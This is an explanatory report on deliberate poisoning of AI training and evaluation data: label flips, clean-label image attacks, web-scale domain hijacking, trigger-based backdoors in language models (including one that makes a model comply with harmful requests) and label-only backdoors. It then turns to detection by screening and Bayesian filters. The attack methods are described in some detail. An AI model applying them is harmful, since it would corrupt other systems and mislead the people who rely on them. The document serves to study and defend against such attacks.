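# Detecting Deliberate Label and Metadata Pollution in AI Training and Evaluation Datasets

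## Where labels come from and who falsifies them

Most AI systems learn from examples paired with answers, called labels. A program that recognises animals in photographs trains on many pictures, each labelled with a word such as "cat" or "dog", and adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. Captions on pictures, tags on songs and votes for the better of two chatbot replies are also labels. Most examples also carry metadata, which is data about the example other than its content, such as who uploaded it, from what address, on what date and under which licence. Developers grade the finished system on a benchmark, which is a set of test questions with an answer key made up of labels.

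Anyone who can change labels can change what a model learns or how it scores on an evaluation. Deliberately falsifying labels or metadata is pollution, though technical researchers mostly call it "poisoning". Developers look for it with screens, which are procedures that score examples or contributors by how suspicious they seem, then remove or review those with the highest scores.

### How labels reach a dataset

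Paid annotators supply many of the labels that researchers trust most. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs used to train a generation of image-recognition systems, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to check whether each candidate picture showed the intended object. An outsider can contribute labels to such a dataset only by becoming an annotator, which on an open marketplace takes little more than signing up.

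Developers can get labels for free from the tags that uploaders write. For example, someone posts a holiday photograph on a sharing site and tags it "beach", and a developer who later collects the site's pictures uses that tag as the label. Anyone with an account can write tags, and nobody checks whether they are true.

Alt text is the description of an image that whoever runs a web page writes into its code, and a browser shows it if the picture fails to load. LAION-400M, a public list of some 400 million image links, took its captions from alt text. *Nightshade* (2023), a paper by Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, points out that ordinary visitors do not normally see this text, so a false description does not make the page worse for them. Outsiders can also corrupt the image-caption pairs, because LAION-400M lists addresses and stores no pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale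 Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that an outsider can buy a lapsed web domain that the list still points to and choose which picture later downloaders get with the old caption. Controlling 0.01% of the dataset this way would have cost about $60.

Because alt text is often poor, many developers now use another model to caption each picture (e.g. "a tabby cat asleep on a red sofa"). Outsiders don't write these captions, but they can still falsify them indirectly. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) cites work in which the attacker pollutes the captioning model, whose false captions then enter the training data of other models.

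User votes are the labels most exposed to falsification. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, anyone with a browser can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Developers can use such votes to rank or train models.

The text used to train language models has no separate labels. During training, each word serves as the correct answer to the words before it, so anyone who can add text to the training data is in effect writing labels. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text an outsider could add through public comment sections alone. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplied together, the three figures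 give about 0.13% of crawled pages, a larger share than the 0.067% of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the training corpus they used for comparison. Wikipedia is also vulnerable because it publishes snapshots for download on a predictable timetable. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker can edit articles just before a snapshot, too late for moderators to undo the change.

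### Accidents, flips and altered examples

Many labels are wrong unintentionally. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three researchers, each with at least three years' experience in the field, marked Reddit posts as toxic or not. On posts from the more heated communities, their agreement before discussion was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unintended errors and disagreements like these are called label noise. It is seldom possible to tell from a single item whether an error was deliberate, since a cat marked "dog" looks the same whether the annotator was tired or malicious. The evidence of intent, if there is any, is in the pattern of errors, when many come from one source or lean towards the same wrong answer.

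The simplest form of pollution is the label flip, which replaces an example's correct label and leaves the example itself unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function. With two classes, 0 and 1, the label y becomes 1 − y; with more classes, y becomes a random label from the remaining ones. A cleverer polluter chooses which examples to flip instead of picking them at random.

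Label flips are dirty-label pollution, meaning that the label visibly does not fit the example. In *Meet Nightshade*, Shan described the standard case to Jon Keegan. Someone posts a picture of a cat with the alt text "a picture of a dog", and a model trained on enough such pairs begins to associate "dog" with cats. Shan added that both people and machines can easily spot the mismatch and discard the pair. His group therefore built a clean-label version, Nightshade, which alters a picture's pixels so that a person still sees a cat but the model processes it as a dog. A human checker will correctly approve the caption "cat" and let the altered picture through.

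The two differ in whether the label fits the content, and a polluter can create a mismatch by changing either one. The Honest Broker's *The Tech Backlash Gets Nastier—and Funnier* (2026) retells the case of an Englishman known as "Mr. Daniels", who replaced the vocals on his library of 2,000 records with the voice of Homer Simpson and uploaded them to the file-sharing network Soulseek. He left the artist tags, album details and file names unchanged, so tags that had been accurate no longer matched the audio.

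### What polluters want

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort attacks by aim. Indiscriminate pollution is meant to make the model worse at everything. For example, Zhao and colleagues cite a spam-filtering experiment in which flipping a small fraction of "spam" labels to "legitimate" markedly weakened the filter. Ordinary testing tends to reveal such damage, but only after the developer has paid for the training.

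In targeted pollution, an attacker tries to teach a model one wrong association without impairing the rest of it. Cinà and colleagues report that a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to Google's image search. A single association like that would barely change an overall accuracy score.

A backdoor is even harder to notice. The polluter adds a signal, called the trigger, to some training examples and gives them all the label he wants. In BadNets, a 2017 experiment that Zhao and colleagues describe, the trigger was a small visual pattern. The trained model misclassified any picture that contained the pattern but handled normal pictures correctly, so a developer who tested it only on clean data would have seen nothing wrong.

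### Motives, and the campaigns of 2026

Money was the first motive for falsifying labels. Well before anyone trained a chatbot on the web, spammers on bookmarking sites were attaching popular tags to unrelated pages to draw visitors. Marketers now practise "AI engine optimisation", which means placing text that favours a brand where chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, remarked in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that the same act might count as poisoning or as a brand campaign, depending on who is judging it. The Nightshade paper raises the possibility of an image generator manipulated to produce Teslas when prompted for "luxury cars".

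Shan told Keegan that companies take artists' work because they can, and that Nightshade might push them to negotiate by making this risky. He would also consider it a win if companies filtered out the altered pictures, since they would no longer be training on them. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

Poison Fountain, which drew press attention in January 2026, aims at outright sabotage. Futurism reported that its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider claimed that its members work for major US AI companies. The project runs a feed of faulty code and prose, which sympathetic site owners pass on to the crawlers that collect training data. Its public following appears small. Zhang and colleagues found that the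 developer had written 53.6% of the posts with a known author in the project's own Reddit forum. They also found that only 4.6% of 3,312 Reddit posts about action against AI concerned data poisoning, not counting posts about Nightshade, which they classed as image cloaking.

By August the press was describing a wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* grouped artists' tools with the deliberate flooding of the web with falsehoods, and AdNews profiled r/poisonai, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts absurd news in a serious tone. The group's best-known success was an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo that falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

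That episode is weak evidence of polluted training, because the software had evidently searched the live web and repeated what it found. According to RTVI's *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, the summary cited a fake local-news site as its source, and DuckDuckGo, which relies on other companies' models, admitted that it had been fooled and corrected the answer. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a similar case, in which a journalist invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours. That timing also suggests live search, since nobody retrains a large model in a day.

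The campaigns' effect on models is unknown. Zhang and colleagues traced the polluted data further than anyone else in this literature, but not as far as a model. They audited 322 samples from Poison Fountain by hand and found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68%. Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many developers build their corpora, had stored 14 documents from the feed between January and June 2026. It had stored far more from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense, and one Nepenthes page had reached FineWeb, a published training corpus. A public code-cleaning pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, nearly as much as the 95.0% it kept of ordinary code from GitHub. This matters only if somebody first uploads the code to public repositories, where that pipeline gets its material. For prose, the share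 kept ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the pipeline.

The researchers did not train any models on this material. Fourteen documents with unrelated errors would probably have no measurable effect on a large model. Experiments have planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents, but all 250 contained the same trigger. Commercial laboratories don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what their filters discard, so outsiders cannot tell whether such documents reach the training data.

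### How to measure a screen

To test a screen, a researcher needs data in which the polluted items are already known, usually because the researcher polluted them. Recall is the share of polluted items that the screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are polluted.

Most screens give each item a score, and the user picks the cut-off above which an item is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all cut-offs in one number. It equals the probability that a random polluted item scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

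A screen can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have very low precision when few items are polluted. In a dataset of a million items, 1,000 of them polluted, a screen with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag 950 polluted items and 19,980 clean ones, so its precision would be about 4.5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
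| Clean | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 20,930, or about 4.5%. More than 95 of every 100 flags fall on clean items, simply because there are 999 times as many clean items to be wrong about. In general, if p is the polluted share of the data (the base rate), r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

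If a tenth of the data were polluted, the same screen would have a precision of 84%. If only one item in a thousand were polluted, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% for half the flags to be correct.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. If the scores of clean and polluted items follow normal distributions with equal variance, the screen in the table has an AUROC of about 0.996.

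Published detectors show the same effect at much higher base rates. When Zhang and colleagues compared language models as detectors of toxic posts, 14.6% of the sample was toxic, and the model with the highest recall (0.98) had a precision of 0.50. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 17%. If one post in a thousand were toxic, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of roughly 0.6%.

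The effect of low precision depends on what the developer does with flagged items. Deleting all 20,930 removes 2% of the clean data, which a developer with a web-sized corpus may readily accept. Sending them to human reviewers means 22 inspections for each polluted item found. Either way, 50 polluted items stay in the dataset, about 0.005% of what remains after deletion. An even smaller share can be enough for an attack to work. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes a simulated attack in which the researchers identified LAION-400M images whose domains were for sale and replaced them only in a local copy. With 0.00025% of the data polluted, the attack succeeded 60% of the time in making a model misclassify a chosen picture, though in a dataset that large this share was still 1,000 images.

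## How false labels change a trained model

The damage from false labels depends on how many there are, whether they err in the same direction, and whether they concern the same subject. A model can learn well from data with many random mistakes because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Errors in the same direction add up, so a few hundred about one subject can change how a model handles that subject, even in a dataset of a million examples.

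### Random and one-sided flips

If 100 messages are so alike that a spam filter cannot tell them apart, and 60 of them are spam, a filter trained on correct labels will block every message of this kind, because blocking them is right more often than wrong.

Now suppose someone flips 30% of the labels at random, in both directions. Of the 60 spam messages, 42 keep the label "spam", and 12 of the 40 legitimate ones are relabeled as spam. That makes 54 out of 100, still a majority, so the filter keeps blocking. A polluter who flips 30% of the spam labels and none of the legitimate ones does more harm with fewer changes, 18 instead of 30. Only 42 messages are then labeled "spam", so the filter lets all 100 through.

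The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let q be the true probability that an item with certain features is positive (here, spam). Let r10 be the share of positive items whose label somebody flips to negative, and r01 the share of negative items flipped to positive. Among items with these features, the share that carry a positive label is then

q′ = (1 − r10)·q + r01·(1 − q) = r01 + (1 − r10 − r01)·q.

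A learner sees only the labels, so with enough data it estimates q′ and answers "positive" when q′ exceeds 1/2. Solving for q, and assuming that r10 and r01 add up to less than 1, gives the true probability above which it answers "positive":

q > (1/2 − r01) / (1 − r10 − r01).

The threshold stays at 1/2 when the two flip rates are equal, because the numerator is then half the denominator, and moves away from 1/2 when the rates differ.

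| Positive labels flipped (r10) | Negative labels flipped (r01) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

If 30% of the positive labels are flipped and none of the negative ones are, the learner predicts "positive" only for items whose true probability of being positive is at least 0.71. If 50% of the positive labels are flipped, it never predicts "positive", even for items that are certainly positive.

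Random flips have even less effect when there are more classes, because the errors spread out. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and somebody replaces 80% of the labels with a random wrong one. Unmistakable pictures of cats would still be labeled "cat" 20% of the time, and each of the nine wrong labels would appear only about 9% of the time, so "cat" would remain the most common label. If all the false labels were "dog", replacing just over 50% of the cat labels would make "dog" the most common.

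Random flips still increase the amount of data the learner needs. If labels flip at the same rate r in both directions, the gap between the share of positive labels and 1/2 is multiplied by 1 − 2r, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. At r = 0.3, the learner needs about six times as many examples. The 1 − 2r formula describes an ideal learner with unlimited data, whereas a real network can memorise individual wrong labels.

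One-sided flips also have a limited effect, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71 changes the answer only for items whose true probability lies between those values. Few photographs of cats are borderline cases, so flipping 30% of all "cat" labels evenly would barely affect an ideal learner. To reverse a clear-cut answer, the polluter needs false labels to outnumber true ones. That takes many false labels for a whole class but may take only a few for a small group of similar items. The formula applies to each such group separately.

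### Few examples per concept

Training sets for image generators are huge, but only a small part of each concerns any one subject. *Nightshade* calls this concept sparsity and measures it in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned pictures. Over 92% of the nouns in the captions each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures (0.04%). Even ten words common in prompts for the image generator Midjourney each appeared with only 0.07% of the pictures on average. Counting related words as well (e.g. "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog") raised the figures, but over 92% of concepts still had fewer than 0.2% of the pictures.

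Earlier work on classifiers suggested that a polluter needs to corrupt 5% of the training data to plant a backdoor and 20% to degrade a model generally. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, 5% is 30 million. The polluter needs far fewer if the false pairs compete only with the clean pairs on the same subject.

The researchers tested this with plain mismatched captions. They chose 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) and gave each an unrelated substitute, such as "cat" for "dog". They trained one image generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also updated three existing generators, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new image-caption pairs each. The attack counted as successful if a generator asked for a dog, for example, produced something else, as judged by human raters and separately by an automatic classifier. Clean models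 produced the wrong concept less than 8% of the time, according to the classifier.

The generator trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean training pairs related to each concept. Adding 500 false pairs, or 0.05% of the dataset, gave a success rate of 82% by human judgement and 77% by the classifier. With 1,000 false pairs, the rates rose to 98% and 92%. The three existing generators were harder to change, but the success rate still reached 85% with 750 false pairs and over 90% with 1,000. Art styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture. Rarer concepts were also easier to corrupt. A concept's frequency predicted this better when the count included related words.

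The 500 false pairs outweighed 2,260 clean ones, probably partly because the clean pairs included some about related words, so fewer of them concerned the exact word under attack. The researchers also suggest that ordinary captioned pictures vary so much that the adjustments they cause in the model partly cancel out, whereas false pairs that all show the same substitute push the model in one direction.

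The results for the existing generators are less dramatic than they look. These models had already seen about 986,000 related pictures per concept, but the 750 false pairs were added during a later update on only 100,000 pairs. If that update had the same mix of subjects as the original data, it contained about 160 clean pairs per concept, and the false pairs outnumbered them by more than four to one. The experiment therefore shows that a polluter can overwrite what a model has learned by getting enough false pairs into a small update, but not that 750 false pairs would have the same effect among 986,000 related pictures in a single training run.

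Another of the group's experiments suggests that the number of polluted pictures needed to corrupt a concept rises with the amount of related clean data. The researchers used their altered pictures, which are several times as potent as mismatched captions, and added clean pairs on related subjects to the training data of the model trained from scratch. The number of altered pictures needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the related clean data, averaging 2% of it. At that rate, a polluter would need nearly 20,000 altered pictures to corrupt a common concept with 986,000 clean ones, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the range the researchers tested.

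The damage also spreads to neighbouring concepts. After the researchers aimed 100 altered pictures at one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, the model failed on 85% of requests for that concept and 76% of requests for its closest relatives. It failed on 5% of requests for unrelated concepts, no worse than a clean model. When the researchers attacked 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, the model's output became worse than that of a 2017 system, even for prompts that nobody had attacked. This larger attack used 25,000 altered pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones in the update, which is more than a trace amount.

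Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for this collapse in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They treat training as matching a map of words to a map of visual features, and prove that their measure of the task's difficulty rises with the number of polluted concepts. They argue that beyond some point no practical model can fit all the contradictory pairs, so the trained model learns a distorted compromise and produces meaningless images for many ordinary words. Pairing unaltered pictures with the wrong captions causes the collapse with fewer polluted concepts than altering the pictures does.

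### When clean examples do not compete

To make a model draw cats when prompted for "dog", a polluter has to outweigh all the correctly labeled pictures of dogs. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, hardly ever occurs in clean data, so few clean examples, if any, show the model how to respond to it correctly. Adding more clean data then dilutes the false examples without contradicting them.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis found early evidence that false captions can change models that learn to match pictures with captions. They used two datasets from the web, one with three million picture-caption pairs and the other with 15 million. They first targeted a single picture, adding several copies of it with captions that described something else, such as basketball. Three such pairs among three million made the model misclassify that picture as intended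 40% of the time. Three pairs were enough because the model only had to memorise one picture, and the attack would not affect other pictures of the same subject.

A backdoor, which has to work on any picture that contains the trigger, took more polluted examples. With 300, or 0.01% of the data, a small checkerboard patch produced the chosen answer about half the time. Carlini and Terzis then varied the amount of clean data. To save computing time, they measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of pictures with the patch, which tracks the success of the attack. With 300 polluted examples, the effect was about the same in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of three million. With 75, it held in datasets of up to a million examples but weakened at two and three million. So the share of polluted data mattered only when the number of polluted examples was too low. Larger models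 were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and always worked on one with 30 million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the same kind of test on language models at much larger scale. They polluted text rather than labels in the usual sense. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 polluted documents into the training text. Each polluted document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

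The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned documents.

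They found the same pattern when the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They also found it at a later stage of training, when developers teach a model to answer requests by showing it questions paired with good answers, so the data are closer to labelled examples. The researchers polluted such data so that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of polluted pairs and hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

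These results are good evidence that the percentage of poisoned training data is the wrong way to judge the risk of a backdoor, but weaker evidence that 250 documents could harm a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and commercial models can be much bigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in early training did not survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors that did survive such training, especially in larger models, but they had inserted those backdoors after the early stage.

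### A backdoor made of labels alone

In all of these backdoor experiments, the polluter put the trigger into the training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attack called FLIP can create a backdoor by changing some labels and leaving every picture as it was. A developer who collects the pictures himself and hires outsiders only to label them is therefore still vulnerable to backdoors.

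FLIP makes a model respond to a trigger that was absent from its training data. Each training example slightly adjusts the model's parameters. Some ordinary pictures of trucks, if labelled "deer", adjust them in nearly the same direction as a truck with the trigger on it would. FLIP selects a set of pictures whose false labels together have this effect.

Jha and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. They wanted the trained model to classify trucks as deer whenever a trigger was present. One trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, and another was a change to three pixels.

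| Labels changed | Accuracy on clean pictures (wave trigger) | Success, wave trigger | Success, three-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 29.9% |

With 3% of the labels changed, the wave pattern worked on nearly every truck, while overall accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points. A developer could easily mistake this drop for the effect of ordinary label noise. A third trigger, small black-and-white patches in the corners, worked even better than the wave. The three-pixel trigger never worked well, so changing labels alone cannot install every backdoor.

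Which pictures are relabelled matters a great deal. Relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer took about ten times as many flips, and accuracy on clean pictures fell quickly. Choosing the pictures that most resembled the trigger, pixel by pixel, did no better than choosing at random, so a person looking through the mislabelled trucks would be unlikely to work out the trigger.

Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the experiment independently in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They trained three models using the false labels the FLIP researchers had released and got an average success rate of 99.7% with the wave pattern. They also generated their own false labels for three other pairs of classes, such as one meant to make a model classify dogs as cats, and the success rates ranged from 94% to 99%. With corner patches, their success rate was only 32%, but they put a patch in only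 one corner instead of four, so this is weak evidence about the original result.

They counted 1,297 pictures of trucks among the 1,500 whose labels were changed, which makes FLIP similar to the one-sided flips described above. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so changing 3% of the dataset's labels changed about 26% of that class. In the two-class formula, a one-sided flip rate of 26% raises the threshold to 0.68, which a clear picture of a truck would still pass. This is consistent with the polluted model's good performance on ordinary pictures. Because the changes are concentrated in one class, a screen is more likely to detect an anomaly if it checks each class separately. Later tests of screens against FLIP give some evidence of how much that helps.

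To use FLIP, an attacker has to know most of the training pictures in advance and control the labels of the ones he selects. The attack weakens as he knows fewer of the pictures. An annotator who receives a random tenth of them could change the labels of only about a tenth of those he selected. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which model the developer will train. False labels designed for one network worked 98% of the time on a larger one of the same family, but only 40% of the time when the developer started from a large model already trained on other pictures and adjusted just its last layer.

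A malicious label supplier could meet the first two conditions more easily if the labels came from a model. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, and researchers had regarded this as a protection against backdoors. Jha and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary backdoor does not survive distillation. The trigger worked 99.9% of the time on the larger model but 0.2% of the time on the smaller one. However, the larger model's answers are probabilities (e.g. 90% truck, 10% deer), which give an attacker more ways to alter them than a choice between ten labels. When the researchers adapted FLIP to alter those probabilities, the backdoor reached the smaller model, and the attack was stronger than the version that flips whole labels.

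## Screening tags and text with Bayesian spam filters

People who falsify labels in bulk tend to reuse the same tags, web addresses and account names. A screen can use this repetition by counting how often each one appears in known bad items and in known good ones. E-mail spam filters have done this since the 1990s with a method called naive Bayes, and the same method works on the tags and captions in a dataset.

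### From counts to a probability

Suppose the moderators of a photo-sharing site check 10,000 uploads by hand and find 1,000 with false tags (bad) and 9,000 with accurate tags (good). The filter splits each upload's text into tokens, here single tags, and counts them. The tag "free-download" appears on 200 of the bad uploads (20%) and 90 of the good ones (1%). Its likelihood ratio is 20 because it is 20 times as common among bad uploads. The tag "wallpaper" appears on 300 bad uploads (30%) and 900 good ones (10%), so its likelihood ratio is 3.

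Before anyone looks at its tags, the odds that a new upload is bad are 1,000 to 9,000, or 1 to 9. These are the prior odds. Bayes' theorem says to multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. For an upload with both tags, naive Bayes gives

odds = (1/9) × 20 × 3 = 6.67.

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 6.67 / 7.67 = 0.87. In general, for an item with tokens t1 to tn,

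odds(bad) = P(bad)/P(good) × P(t1 | bad)/P(t1 | good) × … × P(tn | bad)/P(tn | good).

Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. In base 10, the example becomes −0.954 + 1.301 + 0.477 = 0.824, and 10 to the power 0.824 is again 6.67. Each token therefore has a fixed weight, which is positive if the token is more common in bad items and negative if it is more common in good ones. The filter adds up these weights.

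Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tags are independent, meaning that among bad uploads, having one tag does not change the chance of having the other, and likewise among good uploads. The method is called "naive" because of this assumption, which is seldom true. If everyone who wrote "free-download" also wrote "wallpaper", the second tag would add no information, and the correct odds would be 20 to 9, a probability of 0.69 rather than 0.87. Because related words tend to occur together, naive Bayes often gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even when it ranks items sensibly.

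Rare tokens can also mislead the filter. A tag that appears on three bad uploads and no good ones has an infinite likelihood ratio, so the filter would flag every item that carried it. The usual remedy, called smoothing, is to add a few imaginary items to the counts. Adding one upload with the tag and one without it to each group changes the ratio to 4/1,002 divided by 1/9,002, or about 36. But because the groups differ in size, a tag that nobody has ever used would get a ratio of about 9, which the filter would treat as strong evidence that an upload is bad.

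The last step is to choose a threshold. Let p be the probability that an item is bad. Deleting it risks losing a good item, at an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of that loss. Keeping it risks letting a bad one through, at an expected cost of p times the cost of that miss. Deletion is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > cost of losing a good item / cost of missing a bad one.

The right-hand side is large for e-mail, because losing a message from a friend or employer matters far more than receiving one more advertisement, but it is often small for a dataset. If one missed bad item does as much harm as the loss of 20 good ones, the developer should delete everything with a probability above 1/21, or about 5%. At that threshold, the developer would delete the upload in the example even if only one upload in a thousand were bad, since the two tags would then give odds of 60 to 999, or a probability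 of 5.7%.

### How e-mail filters developed

Early spam filters used hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that contained a certain phrase. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, objected that users had to keep rewriting the rules as spam changed, and that a rule gave a yes or no without any degree of confidence. They instead trained a naive Bayes classifier, which recorded whether each word appeared in a message but not how often.

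They first dropped words that appeared fewer than three times, then kept the 500 features with the highest mutual information. This quantity measures how much knowing whether a token is present reduces uncertainty about whether the message is junk:

MI(token; class) = Σ P(token, class) · log [ P(token, class) / (P(token) · P(class)) ],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of token present or absent and message junk or legitimate. A token scores highly only if it separates the two classes and is common enough for that to matter.

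The researchers also gave the filter about 35 phrases, such as "only $", and about 20 features other than words, including the sender's domain type, the time of arrival and the share of punctuation in the subject line. They trained it on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Their published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| What the filter used | Junk missed (of 175) | Legitimate mail flagged (of 76) |
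|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 5 |
| Words and phrases | 10 | 4 |
| Words, phrases and other features | 3 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from the features outside the text, which correspond to a dataset's metadata. The test was small, though, and the legitimate messages were ones that users had chosen to keep, so the researchers ran a second test on everything one user received in a week. The filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories that the user did not much care about.

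Both tests used a threshold of 99.9%, which implies that losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting a junk message through. Sahami and colleagues doubted that the classifier's probabilities were accurate, because of the independence assumption, but they judged the threshold reasonable based on the values the classifier produced.

They also tried splitting junk into pornography and everything else, expecting the more detailed categories to improve the filter. Instead, the share of junk it caught fell from 94% to 77%. They mainly attributed the drop to having fewer examples in each category, which made the estimates for each word less reliable. Anyone who sorts polluted data by type before training a filter faces the same trade-off between more detailed categories and more examples in each.

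The method became popular with programmers after Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that a hobbyist could write in an afternoon's worth of code. He had spent six months on hand-written rules. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch without more false alarms. His statistical filter worked as follows:

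1. Count every token in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, including the headers and the formatting code, and double the legitimate counts.
2. Give each token a spam probability, which is its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and legitimate mail. Keep the result between 0.01 and 0.99, and use 0.4 for unfamiliar tokens.
3. In a new message, take the 15 tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5.
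4. Multiply the 15 probabilities to get A, multiply their complements (1 − p) to get B, and flag the message if A / (A + B) exceeds 0.9.

This is the odds formula again, with prior odds of 1 to 1. In one borderline case, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a probability of 0.99, "shortest" and "mandatory" each had 0.047, and ten other words fell in between. The combined probability was 0.9027, just enough to correctly flag the message as spam. Graham also found clues in the counts that he would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

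He doubled the legitimate counts to avoid false alarms. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes this as treating a false alarm as twice as bad as a missed spam, but the effect can be much larger. Doubling halves the likelihood ratio of every token that occurs in both kinds of mail, so ten such tokens can lower the odds of spam by a factor of about 1,000. The protection therefore depends on how many of the 15 tokens occur in both, which makes it harder to interpret than a threshold based on how much worse a false alarm is than a missed spam.

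In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham explained that he had assumed even prior odds because the share of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. Fawcett reports that the daily share of spam in another user's mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. A dataset that has stopped growing is easier to handle because its curators can estimate the share of bad items by checking a random sample.

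Graham's results were far better than those of earlier filters. Over one month his filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages, and it had flagged five of the roughly 7,740 legitimate messages he had received up to then. A 1998 filter by Pantel and Lin caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false alarms. Graham thought much of the gap arose because they ignored the headers and trained on only 626 messages. However, he tested his filter on his own mail, which contained many programming terms that spammers rarely used, so other people could not expect the same results.

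### Rare words and conflicting evidence

Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, improved on two parts of Graham's method. The first was the treatment of rare tokens. If p is a token's observed spam probability and n is the number of messages that contain it, Robinson replaced p with

f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n),

where x is the probability assumed for a token that nobody has seen before and s is the weight of that assumption. He suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. A word seen once, in a spam message, then gets a value of 0.75 instead of 1. If it has appeared in ten messages, all spam, it gets 0.95. A word with no history gets exactly 0.5, which avoids the flaw in the add-one method.

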